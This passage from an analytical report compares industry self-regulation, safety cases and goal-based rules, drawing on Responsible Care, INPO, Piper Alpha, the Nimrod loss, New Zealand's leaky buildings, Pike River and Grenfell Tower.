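Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, covered a longer period and dealt more directly with companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* found that membership reduced accidents.

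| Study | Plants and years | Outcome | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic releases | Slower improvement, but not significant in the strictest test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution | More pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | Fewer accidents |

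Companies under pressure from regulators over pollution were more likely to join Responsible Care. The accident study used this pressure to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. The researchers assumed that the pressure did not itself affect accidents. If that is right, any difference in accidents linked to the pressure must come from membership. The assumption is plausible but could be wrong, because a company under scrutiny for pollution might repair its valves and pipes and so prevent accidents whether or not it joined.

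Both results can be true because they measure different kinds of harm. The accident study counted only events that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, according to slides on the research. Most pollution comes from plants running normally. A company that trained its operators better and maintained its pressure vessels could have fewer explosions but still release as much solvent as before.

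Companies also have more reason to prevent accidents than to cut toxic releases. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and bring it bad publicity. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to the same slides, while many toxic releases are legal and cost the company little. Advice from other members may be enough when a company already wants to avoid a harm, but it is unlikely to be enough when cutting the harm mainly benefits other people. This explanation fits Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning about incentives, but these studies did not test it directly.

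Membership may even have weakened the pressure to cut pollution. King and Lenox worried that a club could act as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. A dirty company could then point to its membership when neighbours or campaigners complained.

Researchers disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found them quite effective and others, including the two on Responsible Care, that suggest they can be counterproductive.

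The industry has since changed the programme. In 2002 its representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The three studies in the table use data from before 2005, when members largely assessed their own compliance. Whether certification helps depends partly on who chooses and pays the certifier.

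### Nuclear operators as "hostages of each other"

The chemical companies created Responsible Care because they shared a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies, and that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry. The harm to other companies shrank once they had set up their self-regulatory scheme. This could mean outsiders correctly saw members as safer, which would fit the later finding on accidents. Or the scheme may have protected companies' reputations whether or not they had improved, which would have weakened their reason to police one another.

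Nuclear plant operators had a stronger version of the same motive. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nuclear power development in the United States halted. Utilities concluded that one more serious accident, at anyone's plant, could ruin them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk.

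The utilities fund INPO and modelled it partly on the US Navy's nuclear programme, which had an excellent safety record. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Staff on loan know how a plant works in practice, and they take what they learn back to their employers.

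INPO's inspectors visit a plant, compare it with standards the industry helped write, and give it a numerical grade. They brief its senior managers and follow up on any faults they found. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has listed insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account, which gives a utility a financial reason to care about its grade.

INPO keeps the grades confidential but shows them to the people who can act on them. At its annual conference for leaders of nuclear companies, it holds a closed session where it shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The executive whose plant ranks last faces peers whose businesses depend on that plant not having an accident.

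INPO's influence seems to come partly from this peer pressure and partly from the government. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the executives and their tough private reviews, rather than federal authority or costly penalties. But INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox (2000) noted that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored its peers knew the NRC could intervene, even if INPO rarely had to call on the agency.

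Other features of the industry also helped. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent heavily on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival, and members could share knowledge without giving away much of an advantage. Spending on safety and sharing knowledge would both be harder in a fiercely competitive industry.

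### Why the evidence for INPO is weaker

Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews to explain in detail how operators changed their behaviour. His account cannot show what would have happened without INPO, because every American nuclear plant takes part and, unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare with. The accident that led to INPO's creation also alarmed regulators, managers and the public, any of whom could have made plants safer.

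A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By the late 2000s they ran more than 90% of the time, and this increase is the statistic most often cited in INPO's favour. Utility officials told Claims Journal that INPO deserved some of the credit. Well-run plants break down less often, so the increase is probably some evidence of good management. But a plant can also raise its output by refuelling faster or less often, and a reactor that runs nearly all year could still have a hidden fault in its emergency cooling.

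Accidents would be a better measure, but serious ones are too rare. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017) summarises the National Academies' study, which noted that rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes are inherently hard to judge. Suppose that 100 reactors run for 40 years without a meltdown. If the true risk were one meltdown every 13 years across the whole fleet, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. An industry would need several decades without a meltdown just to rule out a level of risk that most people would find alarming.

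## Have safety cases made hazardous industries safer?

Safety cases have probably made the British North Sea safer, but nobody can say by how much. Serious oil and gas leaks there have fallen by more than 80% since the late 1990s. But no comparable counts exist from before safety cases became compulsory, and Norway also cut its leaks without adopting the British system. Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air and all 14 people aboard died, although its safety case had taken nearly four years to write.

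### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. A qualified reviewer has to be convinced that the controls are good enough, whereas many inspectors could not judge the American meat plants' plans.

For example, a company's main claim about a platform that compresses natural gas might be that everyone on board can escape if gas leaks from the compressors and ignites. Its argument breaks this into smaller claims, each of which needs evidence. The times in this example are invented.

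| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Valves cut off the gas within a minute, so the fire burns out in half an hour | Valve test records | Do the valves still close after ten winters at sea? |
| The refuge where people gather keeps out smoke and heat for an hour | Fire tests on the walls | What closes the air intakes if the power fails? |
| People can walk from the refuge to the lifeboats | Heat calculations and timed drills | What if the wind blows flames across the route? |

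The smaller claims depend on one another. If a valve sticks open and the fire burns for three hours, a refuge that lasts one hour is not enough, however well its walls were tested. A reviewer therefore has to check both the evidence for each claim and how the claims fit together.

British law also requires the operator to show that it has reduced the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable. A safety case can fail this test even if people could probably escape, because an affordable heat shield might make escape more likely.

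### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump after maintenance, and condensate, a light, highly flammable hydrocarbon, leaked from a flange. The explosions and fire that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database* (Bruce, 1995) reports that the first explosion involved only about 60 kg of gas. If the fire had not spread, the operator might not have had to report the leak.

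The Robens approach had barely reached the North Sea by then. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp describe how a government committee recommended in 1980 that the Department of Energy, rather than HSE, should regulate offshore safety. The department kept its detailed prescriptive rules, which gave companies little reason to study the particular dangers of their own platforms.

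Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, and regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every installation. From the end of November 1995 it was an offence to operate one without a case that HSE had accepted. This arrangement came close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

When HSE's assessors found a problem with a safety case, they sent the company a written note. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 13 notes on problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. Assessors asked one drilling rig's owner how the crew would reach the rear lifeboats during a fire, and the owner agreed to protect the route from heat. Another owner could not show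 that the risks on its rig were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE could also order improvements under the 1974 Act, and had done so at one installation by March 1995.

Most notes had less dramatic results. In a small sample, about 10% led to changes in equipment or significant changes in management, while the rest produced clarifications or extra information. Some companies also submitted the case for a new platform too late for HSE to influence the design much.

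Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the 1995 deadline. HSE accepted many of them only after companies had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that approval was automatic. Companies also knew that experts would examine their cases, which gave them a reason to fix problems before submission. The rig's departure from British waters suggests that owners took the threat of refusal seriously.

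### Did the risk fall?

The most quoted early result is HSE's prediction of a 70% reduction in risk. HSE found 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths on these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.2. HSE warned that other causes had contributed to the reduction, but the Oil & Gas Journal later reported it as one the regime had already achieved.

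The prediction also relied on the companies' own calculations, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. The starting figure looks too high to be typical. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same risk across the industry would have meant 50 deaths a year, equal to the Piper Alpha death toll every three or four years. Either the companies overestimated the original danger or the sample included unusually dangerous platforms.

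Leaks are better evidence, because they actually happened and a leak started the Piper Alpha fire. But leaks before and after the 1992 regulations cannot be compared fairly, because until April 1992 companies reported a leak only if it caused serious injury or stopped work for at least 24 hours. HSE lowered that threshold in April and began its database in October. The number of reports then rose until 1994, probably because companies were getting better at reporting, as Bruce notes.

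The table shows later figures. The older ones come from an HSE press release, WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003). Those from 2022 onward come from unvalidated HSE data that the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) published in its *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026). The table omits two leaks from 2023 that HSE had not yet classified.

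| Period | Major leaks | Significant leaks | Minor leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 | 66 |
| 1999/2000 | 12 | 127 | 95 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 | 128 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 53 |
| 2023 | 0 | 20 | 63 |
| 2024 | 0 | 27 | 65 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

The number of major and significant leaks fell from 152 in 1997/98 to 19 in 2025. Some of this fall happened because the industry shrank after British offshore production peaked in 1999. In February 2026, 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. It was the North Sea's first major leak since 2022 (OEUK, *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026*, 2026).

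Acheampong and colleagues tried to adjust for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth, and found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% over the period. But the downward trend was no longer statistically significant when they added the oil price to the model. Their estimates for individual years also show almost no change until 2004, more than a decade after the regulations.

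Part of the explanation may be that they counted leaks of every size. The total rose from 218 in 1997/98 to 241 in 2001/02 because companies reported more minor leaks, even as serious leaks declined. HSE suspected that the rise in minor leaks was due to better reporting.

But even the serious leaks fell fastest after the regime was well established. They dropped by 9% in the two years to 1999/2000 and by 19% in the next two, when HSE and the industry were jointly campaigning to halve them by 2004. Inspectors concentrated on the worst installations, and HSE published an anonymised ranking of operators. The lowest-ranked company had three serious leaks a year per staffed platform, while two companies had none. The campaign may have caused much of the fall in this period, although inspectors could also use the safety cases to decide what to check.

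### Norway's different route

Norway also has a large offshore industry but regulates it differently. Since the 1980s its law has required companies to supervise their own compliance, a system known as internal control. Unlike HSE, the Norwegian regulator does not formally accept a safety case for each platform.

Norway has improved too. Its offshore safety regulator, Havtil, counted 120 near misses with the potential for a major accident in 2002, but only about 30 a year since 2013. *OLF HC leak reduction project* (Vinnem and Røed, 2012), a report for the Norwegian industry, found an average of 14 leaks a year between 2008 and 2011. Havtil recorded five in 2024 and five in 2025, though the counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of leak. Industry models of leak frequency also show a similar decline in the two countries, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Safety in numbers*.

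So an offshore industry can reduce its leaks without British-style safety cases. This does not show that safety cases are useless, because Norwegian companies must also analyse their own hazards and answer to a regulator. The danger also remained despite the fall in leaks. *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2012) notes several very serious near misses in the previous ten years, some involving leaks that could have caused catastrophic fires.

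### What else changed after Piper Alpha?

Safety cases were introduced alongside better equipment and a new inspectorate, when the industry was in shock. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, three years before the safety case regulations, and companies modified their platforms without waiting for a new law. The arrival of HSE as the new inspectorate in 1991 could have improved safety even under the old rules.

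For its 1995 evaluation, HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to ask 21 companies what had changed their systems for managing safety. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced the changes, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate, because Cullen had recommended safety cases and some companies acted before the law required them. Companies said the safety case regulations accounted for roughly half of their spending in response to the disaster and inquiry, about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

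Most managers thought the biggest changes were in attitudes and procedures rather than equipment. Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases, which suggests many had little involvement in them.

The clearest evidence of a benefit is the specific changes that resulted directly from HSE's questions, such as protected escape routes, replacement mooring lines and better emergency power supplies. These probably made platforms safer, but nobody can calculate how many deaths they prevented. Research on other industries doesn't provide stronger evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) point out that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, and there seems to be no systematic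 review of whether safety cases reduce accidents.

An accepted safety case also does not ensure that a platform is kept in good repair. OEUK (2024) reported no work-related deaths offshore from 2016 to 2022 but called the number of leaks "unacceptably high". In 2018, HSE had already warned the industry that safety standards were stagnating, according to HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE*. Leaks rose in 2024, and HSE discussed them with unions and employers in May 2025. The minutes (HSE, 2025) record the RMT union's concern about maintenance backlogs and workers' fear of speaking up, and note that companies had reported some leaks late.

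### The Nimrod safety case

Between April 2001 and March 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for some 30 years. Another defence company, QinetiQ, had an independent role. The work cost more than £400,000. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan. The aircraft was lost and everyone aboard died.

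The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that the accident had been avoidable. In passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he called the safety case "riddled with errors" and said it had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for three decades.

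That record was real evidence, but weak evidence about a rare fire or the effects of age. Most of those flights took place when the aircraft was younger. Once the team assumed the Nimrod was safe, finding hazards could seem less important than completing the paperwork.

Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as a culture of "paper safety". The military's safety cases were long and obscure, and the ministry routinely outsourced them to industry. The people who operated the aircraft contributed too little. Auditors checked only whether the writers had followed the process, so they could have approved a case without asking whether leaking fuel could catch fire.

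Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind the people writing them to look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness (Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*). The new authority addressed an important weakness of the military system compared with the North Sea, where HSE was separate from the operators and could stop their work.

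### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the method itself is a problem, as well as careless use of it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her criticisms. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. On the imaginary gas platform, an engineer might collect 50 tests in which the valve closed and never look for the conditions that make it stick.

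The reviewer may have the same problem. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, a colleague summarised Leveson's view that regulators can adopt the outlook of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. A reviewer who follows a well-organised argument may check every step but miss a hazard that it omits. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

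In the same discussion, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014, in *The Next Accident Awaits*) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seem to treat them alike. These are experienced practitioners' observations rather than measurements. They cast doubt on the idea that safety cases are especially prone to bias, but aircraft approvals might be biased too.

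Habli and colleagues accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection, but they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. HSE's experience with late submissions shows that this can still happen, and a company that has already built its platform has a strong financial reason to find the design acceptable.

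One remedy is to make someone responsible for proving the safety case wrong. For the gas valve, that person would test it in the worst expected conditions, search other platforms' records for similar valves that had stuck, and include every failure in the case. An independent reviewer could also list the hazards before reading the company's argument, which would make omissions easier to see.

HSE's offshore work gives some support to this approach. About 40% of the notes in its sample concerned the companies' analysis of hazards and risks. On one drilling rig, assessors found fundamental flaws in the calculations, and the owner had to do substantial further analysis and resubmit parts of the safety case. This shows that outside assessors can get errors corrected, but not how many they missed.

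The Nimrod also had an outside adviser, so involving a second organisation is not enough. The challenger needs the expertise to find what the safety case's writers missed, and someone must be willing to stop the operation when the challenger finds serious problems. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the legal scholar Rena Steinzor made a similar point in 2011, when she criticised safety cases for depending on the regulatory culture around them.

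## Why did goal-based rules fail at Pike River, Grenfell and New Zealand's leaky buildings?

In all three failures, the law set a sensible goal, but nobody with the power to stop the work made sure that companies met it. The leaky buildings are the clearest case of a flaw in the rules themselves, because the goal was vague and the damage took years to appear. At Pike River, a regulator with two mining inspectors let the mine keep working despite obvious danger. At Grenfell, unclear guidance made it easier for manufacturers to pass off dangerous products as safe. Better, more detailed rules might have prevented some of the harm, but similar failures have also happened under detailed rules.

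Goal-based rules can fail through faults of design or faults of delivery. A fault of design, such as a goal too vague for anyone to check, would remain even if every company were honest and every inspector well trained. A fault of delivery comes from how people run the system, as when a government hires too few inspectors or a company rigs a test.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

At the start of 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based (that is, goal-based) code to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. Under the old system, 19 government departments administered parts of more than 30 Acts, and its faults were much the same as those the Robens committee criticised in British safety law.

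Under the new code, roofs and outer walls had to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an officially approved method or propose an alternative. The council had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that an alternative would work. Officials had published detailed criteria for judging whether a building would stand up, but only nine lines on judging whether the walls of a house would keep out rain.

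Builders were meanwhile adopting a "Mediterranean" style, with smooth plastered panels, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Traditional walls let any water that got in drain out, but the new walls relied on a perfect seal. When a joint cracked, water soaked into timber frames that were often untreated. An official inquiry led by the former public servant Don Hunn found frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*).

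An owner who used an alternative method had to show that it met the code, and in practice the evidence came from product appraisals. The Building Industry Authority, the national body in charge of the code, could accredit products, but it had accredited only 11, none of them claddings. Manufacturers found its demands too costly and turned to the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), which appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of none of these appraisals that included a specific test of whether the wall kept out the weather. Many councils accepted the appraisals without question.

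Builders could choose whether a council or a private certifier checked their work. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a "race to the bottom" in which developers could look for a lenient district and then a lenient certifier. The law did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction. Some councils judged staff by how quickly they issued permits.

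Hunn and colleagues nevertheless did not consider the checkers a fundamental cause of the leaks, and thought people were blaming them for the failings of a whole industry. This seems too generous, since the checkers often approved drawings that didn't show how the joints would shed water. But even a more careful checker would have had no clear standard for judging the wall.

Signs of New Zealand's leaky-building problem appeared in the mid-1990s, but the damage was hidden inside the walls. Owners who feared for the value of their homes and builders who feared being sued had reason to keep it quiet, and many legal settlements were confidential. The Building Industry Authority did not tell its minister about the problem until 30 April 2002, and its chairman later apologised for the delay (Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*).

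Even then, nobody knew how large the problem was. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated that repairs to apartments with the new claddings would cost between NZ$120 million and NZ$240 million for a decade of building, assuming that half would need repairs at NZ$20,000 each. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes of all kinds could be affected and that fixing them would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 a home (RNZ's *Leaky homes report reveals problem is bigger* (2009)). The number of homes was still very uncertain, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, according to the NZ Herald. The owners of about 9,000 homes could no longer sue because the ten-year limit had passed.

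May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. A builder who is free to choose the method should have to answer for the outcome, but New Zealand developers could wind up their companies after finishing a project, leaving the owners with nobody to sue. In an addendum to their report, Hunn and colleagues found plenty of evidence that this was happening. They also noted that buyers of used cars had better protection than buyers of houses.

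The minister responsible said the inquiry had found that no building constructed in compliance with the code had yet leaked, so the problem was determining which buildings complied (Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002)). But the code required walls to keep out damaging water, so any wall that let it in failed to comply by definition. A goal gives buyers very little protection if officials can apply it only after the damage is done.

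### Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in Pike River, a new coal mine on New Zealand's South Island, and killed 29 men. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) examined both the company and the regulator.

An Act of 1992, which adopted most of the Robens committee's ideas for legislation, required employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. When it came into force, the government repealed the special mining rules that had grown out of earlier disasters. It introduced some new ones in 1999, including requirements on methane, but never issued the codes of practice that were supposed to explain the general duties. The committee had also wanted strong worker participation and a separate safety agency. New Zealand put little emphasis on worker participation and gave the agency's job to its Department of Labour, which had many other responsibilities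 (Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy's *Proposals for reform*).

Nobody had to approve Pike River's safety arrangements before work began. Under the previous law, managers had to submit their plans each year and could not carry out the work until an inspector approved them. The mine instead got its permit from an economic ministry, which did not consult the safety regulator. The first safety inspection was in 2007, after the company had settled the design. Under that design, the company later placed the main ventilation fan underground, which no gassy coal mine had done before. The fan failed when the mine exploded, and the company's health and safety plan was still largely in draft at the time.

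New Zealand had two mining inspectors for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries. Inspectors had once visited large coal mines every week, but by the late 2000s the department planned only four visits a year, each lasting four to eight hours. It had not trained the inspectors to audit a company's safety system. They rarely used their strongest powers. Over five years they made 2,969 negotiated agreements with coal mines, but issued only six notices prohibiting work between 2005 and 2010 (Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy). In February 2010 an internal group warned senior managers that another disaster was possible and asked for a third inspector, but did not get one.

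The warnings at the mine were even clearer. In the 48 days before the explosion, workers and supervisors reported explosive levels of methane 21 times. One of the main gas sensors had been broken for 11 weeks. An insurance survey in July had raised serious concerns about a gas explosion, but the board never saw it. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the directors that gas was "more a nuisance" than a serious problem. The company was short of money, had no source of income besides the mine, and was paying workers a bonus for reaching production targets.

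The regulator did know that the mine's second emergency exit was inadequate, but did not make the company replace it. The exit was a 110-metre ladder up a ventilation shaft, which miners probably could not have climbed in an emergency. An inspector called it unsuitable in April 2010, and in August the regulator asked for a new exit "as soon as possible". In November the company promised one by mid-2011. The regulator was dissatisfied but took no further action. A better exit probably would not have saved the men, who are thought to have died in the explosion or soon afterwards. But the commission concluded that the regulator should have stopped the riskiest form of mining until the company had built a new exit.

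The wording of the law made the rules harder to enforce in such cases. The 1999 regulations often required employers only to "take all practicable steps" to meet a specific rule, such as the one on a second exit. The commission thought this wording made sense for a general duty but not for a basic requirement, and wanted it removed.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the new cladding on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. English building law sets functional requirements, which describe what a building must do. For example, outer walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height and use. In 2019 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the tower's walls had not met this requirement and had actively helped the fire to spread. Its final report of September 2024 explained how such walls came to be approved.

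Official guidance recommended that the outer surface of a tall building meet a standard called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests of how the surface burned. An aluminium panel could meet it even with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Another passage recommended that insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings be hard to burn, but did not make clear whether a panel's core counted as filler. Many designers treated the guidance as law, so a panel with the right certificate seemed to comply.

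The companies refurbishing Grenfell Tower should have established that the whole wall was safe. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each relied on others to do so, and the fire engineers never completed their safety strategy. The council's building control department then approved the work, though its surveyor was overworked and knew little about the dangers of the cladding panels.

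The evidence on which they all relied was also misleading. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation:

- Arconic, which made the panels, hid test results showing how badly they burned when folded into the box-like shape used on the tower.
- Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and left them out of its description of the test.
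- Kingspan, whose insulation was also on the tower, used a test of one complete wall to claim that its product was suitable for tall buildings in general.

The government had been warned as well. In 2001 it paid for a large test in which panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but it did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people, and the coroner later asked ministers to review the guidance. The inquiry found that officials had shown no urgency, partly because the government was intent on cutting regulation.

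### Was the design or the delivery at fault?

| Failure | Faults of design | Faults of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky buildings | No measurable standard for keeping out rain; certifiers competing for builders' business; builders able to escape liability | Appraisals without weather tests; late warning to the minister |
| Pike River | No approval of safety plans before mining; "practicable" attached to basic rules | Two inspectors; missing codes of practice; no action over known dangers |
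| Grenfell | Ambiguous guidance; a surface test that could miss a flammable core | Rigged and hidden tests; unpublished government results; weak building control |

The leaky buildings were mainly a failure of design. Hiring more inspectors would have caught some careless work, but inspectors had no agreed way to tell whether a new type of wall would last. Learning was also too slow, and Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. It also distinguishes risk, which people can assess, from uncertainty about how a new system will turn out. Insurers and courts could not put a price on a kind of failure nobody yet understood. Any goal-based system faces this problem when companies introduce new products faster than anyone can learn how they fail.

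At Pike River, the rules failed mainly because they were poorly implemented. Mining engineers had long understood methane, and gas readings provided feedback almost daily. The company ignored the readings, and the inspectors had neither the time nor the training to examine them. The inspectors were visibly dismayed when the commission showed them examples of the mine's safety records at its hearings. The commission judged the 1992 Act generally fit for purpose and found that New Zealand had gone wrong mainly in putting it into practice.

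Grenfell is harder to classify. Either honest test results or clear guidance might have kept the panels off the tower. Anyone designing a system that lets manufacturers supply the evidence for their own products should expect some to cheat, so the system's designers bear some responsibility for leaving the evidence unchecked.

The two kinds of fault are often connected. Goal-based rules need more expert inspectors than prescriptive ones, yet New Zealand adopted them while it was trying to reduce the role of government. Its labour department saw the employer's primary responsibility for safety as a reason to do less itself, which the commission said was contrary to the Act. *The Leaky buildings Crisis* describes a "sinister form" of light-handed regulation, in which a potentially effective law goes unenforced because the regulator lacks resources. If a government chooses goal-based rules partly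 to save money, that choice may therefore itself cause the failure of delivery.

### Would prescriptive rules have failed too?

Supporters of goal-based rules can point out that Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar problems with leaky buildings under more prescriptive codes. According to figures cited by Hunn and colleagues, more than half of 800 apartment complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 leaked. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) also questions the common view that New Zealand's performance-based law was itself the failure.

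May accepts that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules, but thinks officials would have found and dealt with them before they became a crisis. The dates support this. In 1996 Vancouver suspended most use of one of the claddings, and North Carolina moved to require drainage behind it. New Zealand did not appoint its inquiry until 2002. The North American codes specified how to build a wall, so although they did not prevent the problem, they gave officials something definite to change once they knew a method was failing.

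Hunn and colleagues noted that New Zealand companies building large numbers of houses to tried and tested designs generally avoided the leaks, although they worked under the same code as other builders. Their houses tended to have simpler shapes, which may partly explain the difference. The comparison still suggests that the freedom to use new methods caused the leaks, and that builders lost little by keeping to familiar ones.

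The best evidence that prescriptive rules would have failed at Pike River comes from the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion in April 2010 killed 29 workers, the same number as at Pike River seven months later. American inspectors had cited the mine for 684 violations in the previous 18 months but had not used their stronger powers. New Zealand's old rules had not prevented disasters either. In 1967 an explosion at the Strongman mine killed 19 men after inspectors had learned of dangerous practices there and failed to act.

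Robin Hughes, a former chief inspector of mines, disagreed. He told the commission that the explosion originated in the repeal of the old coal mining law, which turned the inspectorate into "an ambulance at the bottom of the cliff" (Caruana, in *NZ mines inspectorate an "ambulance": Hughes*). Hughes was defending the system he had once run, but the timing gives his argument some force. An inspector who had to approve the plans could have rejected the underground fan before anyone installed it. Weekly visits would also have made seven weeks of dangerous gas readings much harder to miss. However, these advantages came from licensing and frequent inspection, which a government can combine with goal-based duties, as Britain did in the North Sea.

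Grenfell shows that a detailed standard can also be the wrong one. Class 0 was fairly precise, and a certificate credited the panels with meeting it, so making Class 0 compulsory would not have kept them off the tower. A ban on combustible cladding would have, and by 2001 the government had a test result that justified one.

### Which detailed rules came back?

After each of the three inquiries, the government kept its goal-based rules and added detailed ones for the hazard that had killed people or ruined their homes.

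New Zealand's Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority and required the bodies that approve building work to be accredited. Officials also rewrote the approved method for outer walls to call for a drained gap behind the cladding on walls at higher risk of leaking, and for treated timber in most outer frames. Builders could still propose another design, but they and the council now had a detailed one to compare it with.

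The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy recommended banning underground main fans in coal mines, requiring every mine to have a ventilation officer and setting minimum standards for gas monitoring. It also recommended that inspectors assess a mine's plans for controlling its main hazards before work began. In 2013 the government created a separate safety regulator, WorkSafe, and issued new mining regulations as part of a programme to carry out the recommendations (MBIE's *Responding to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy*).

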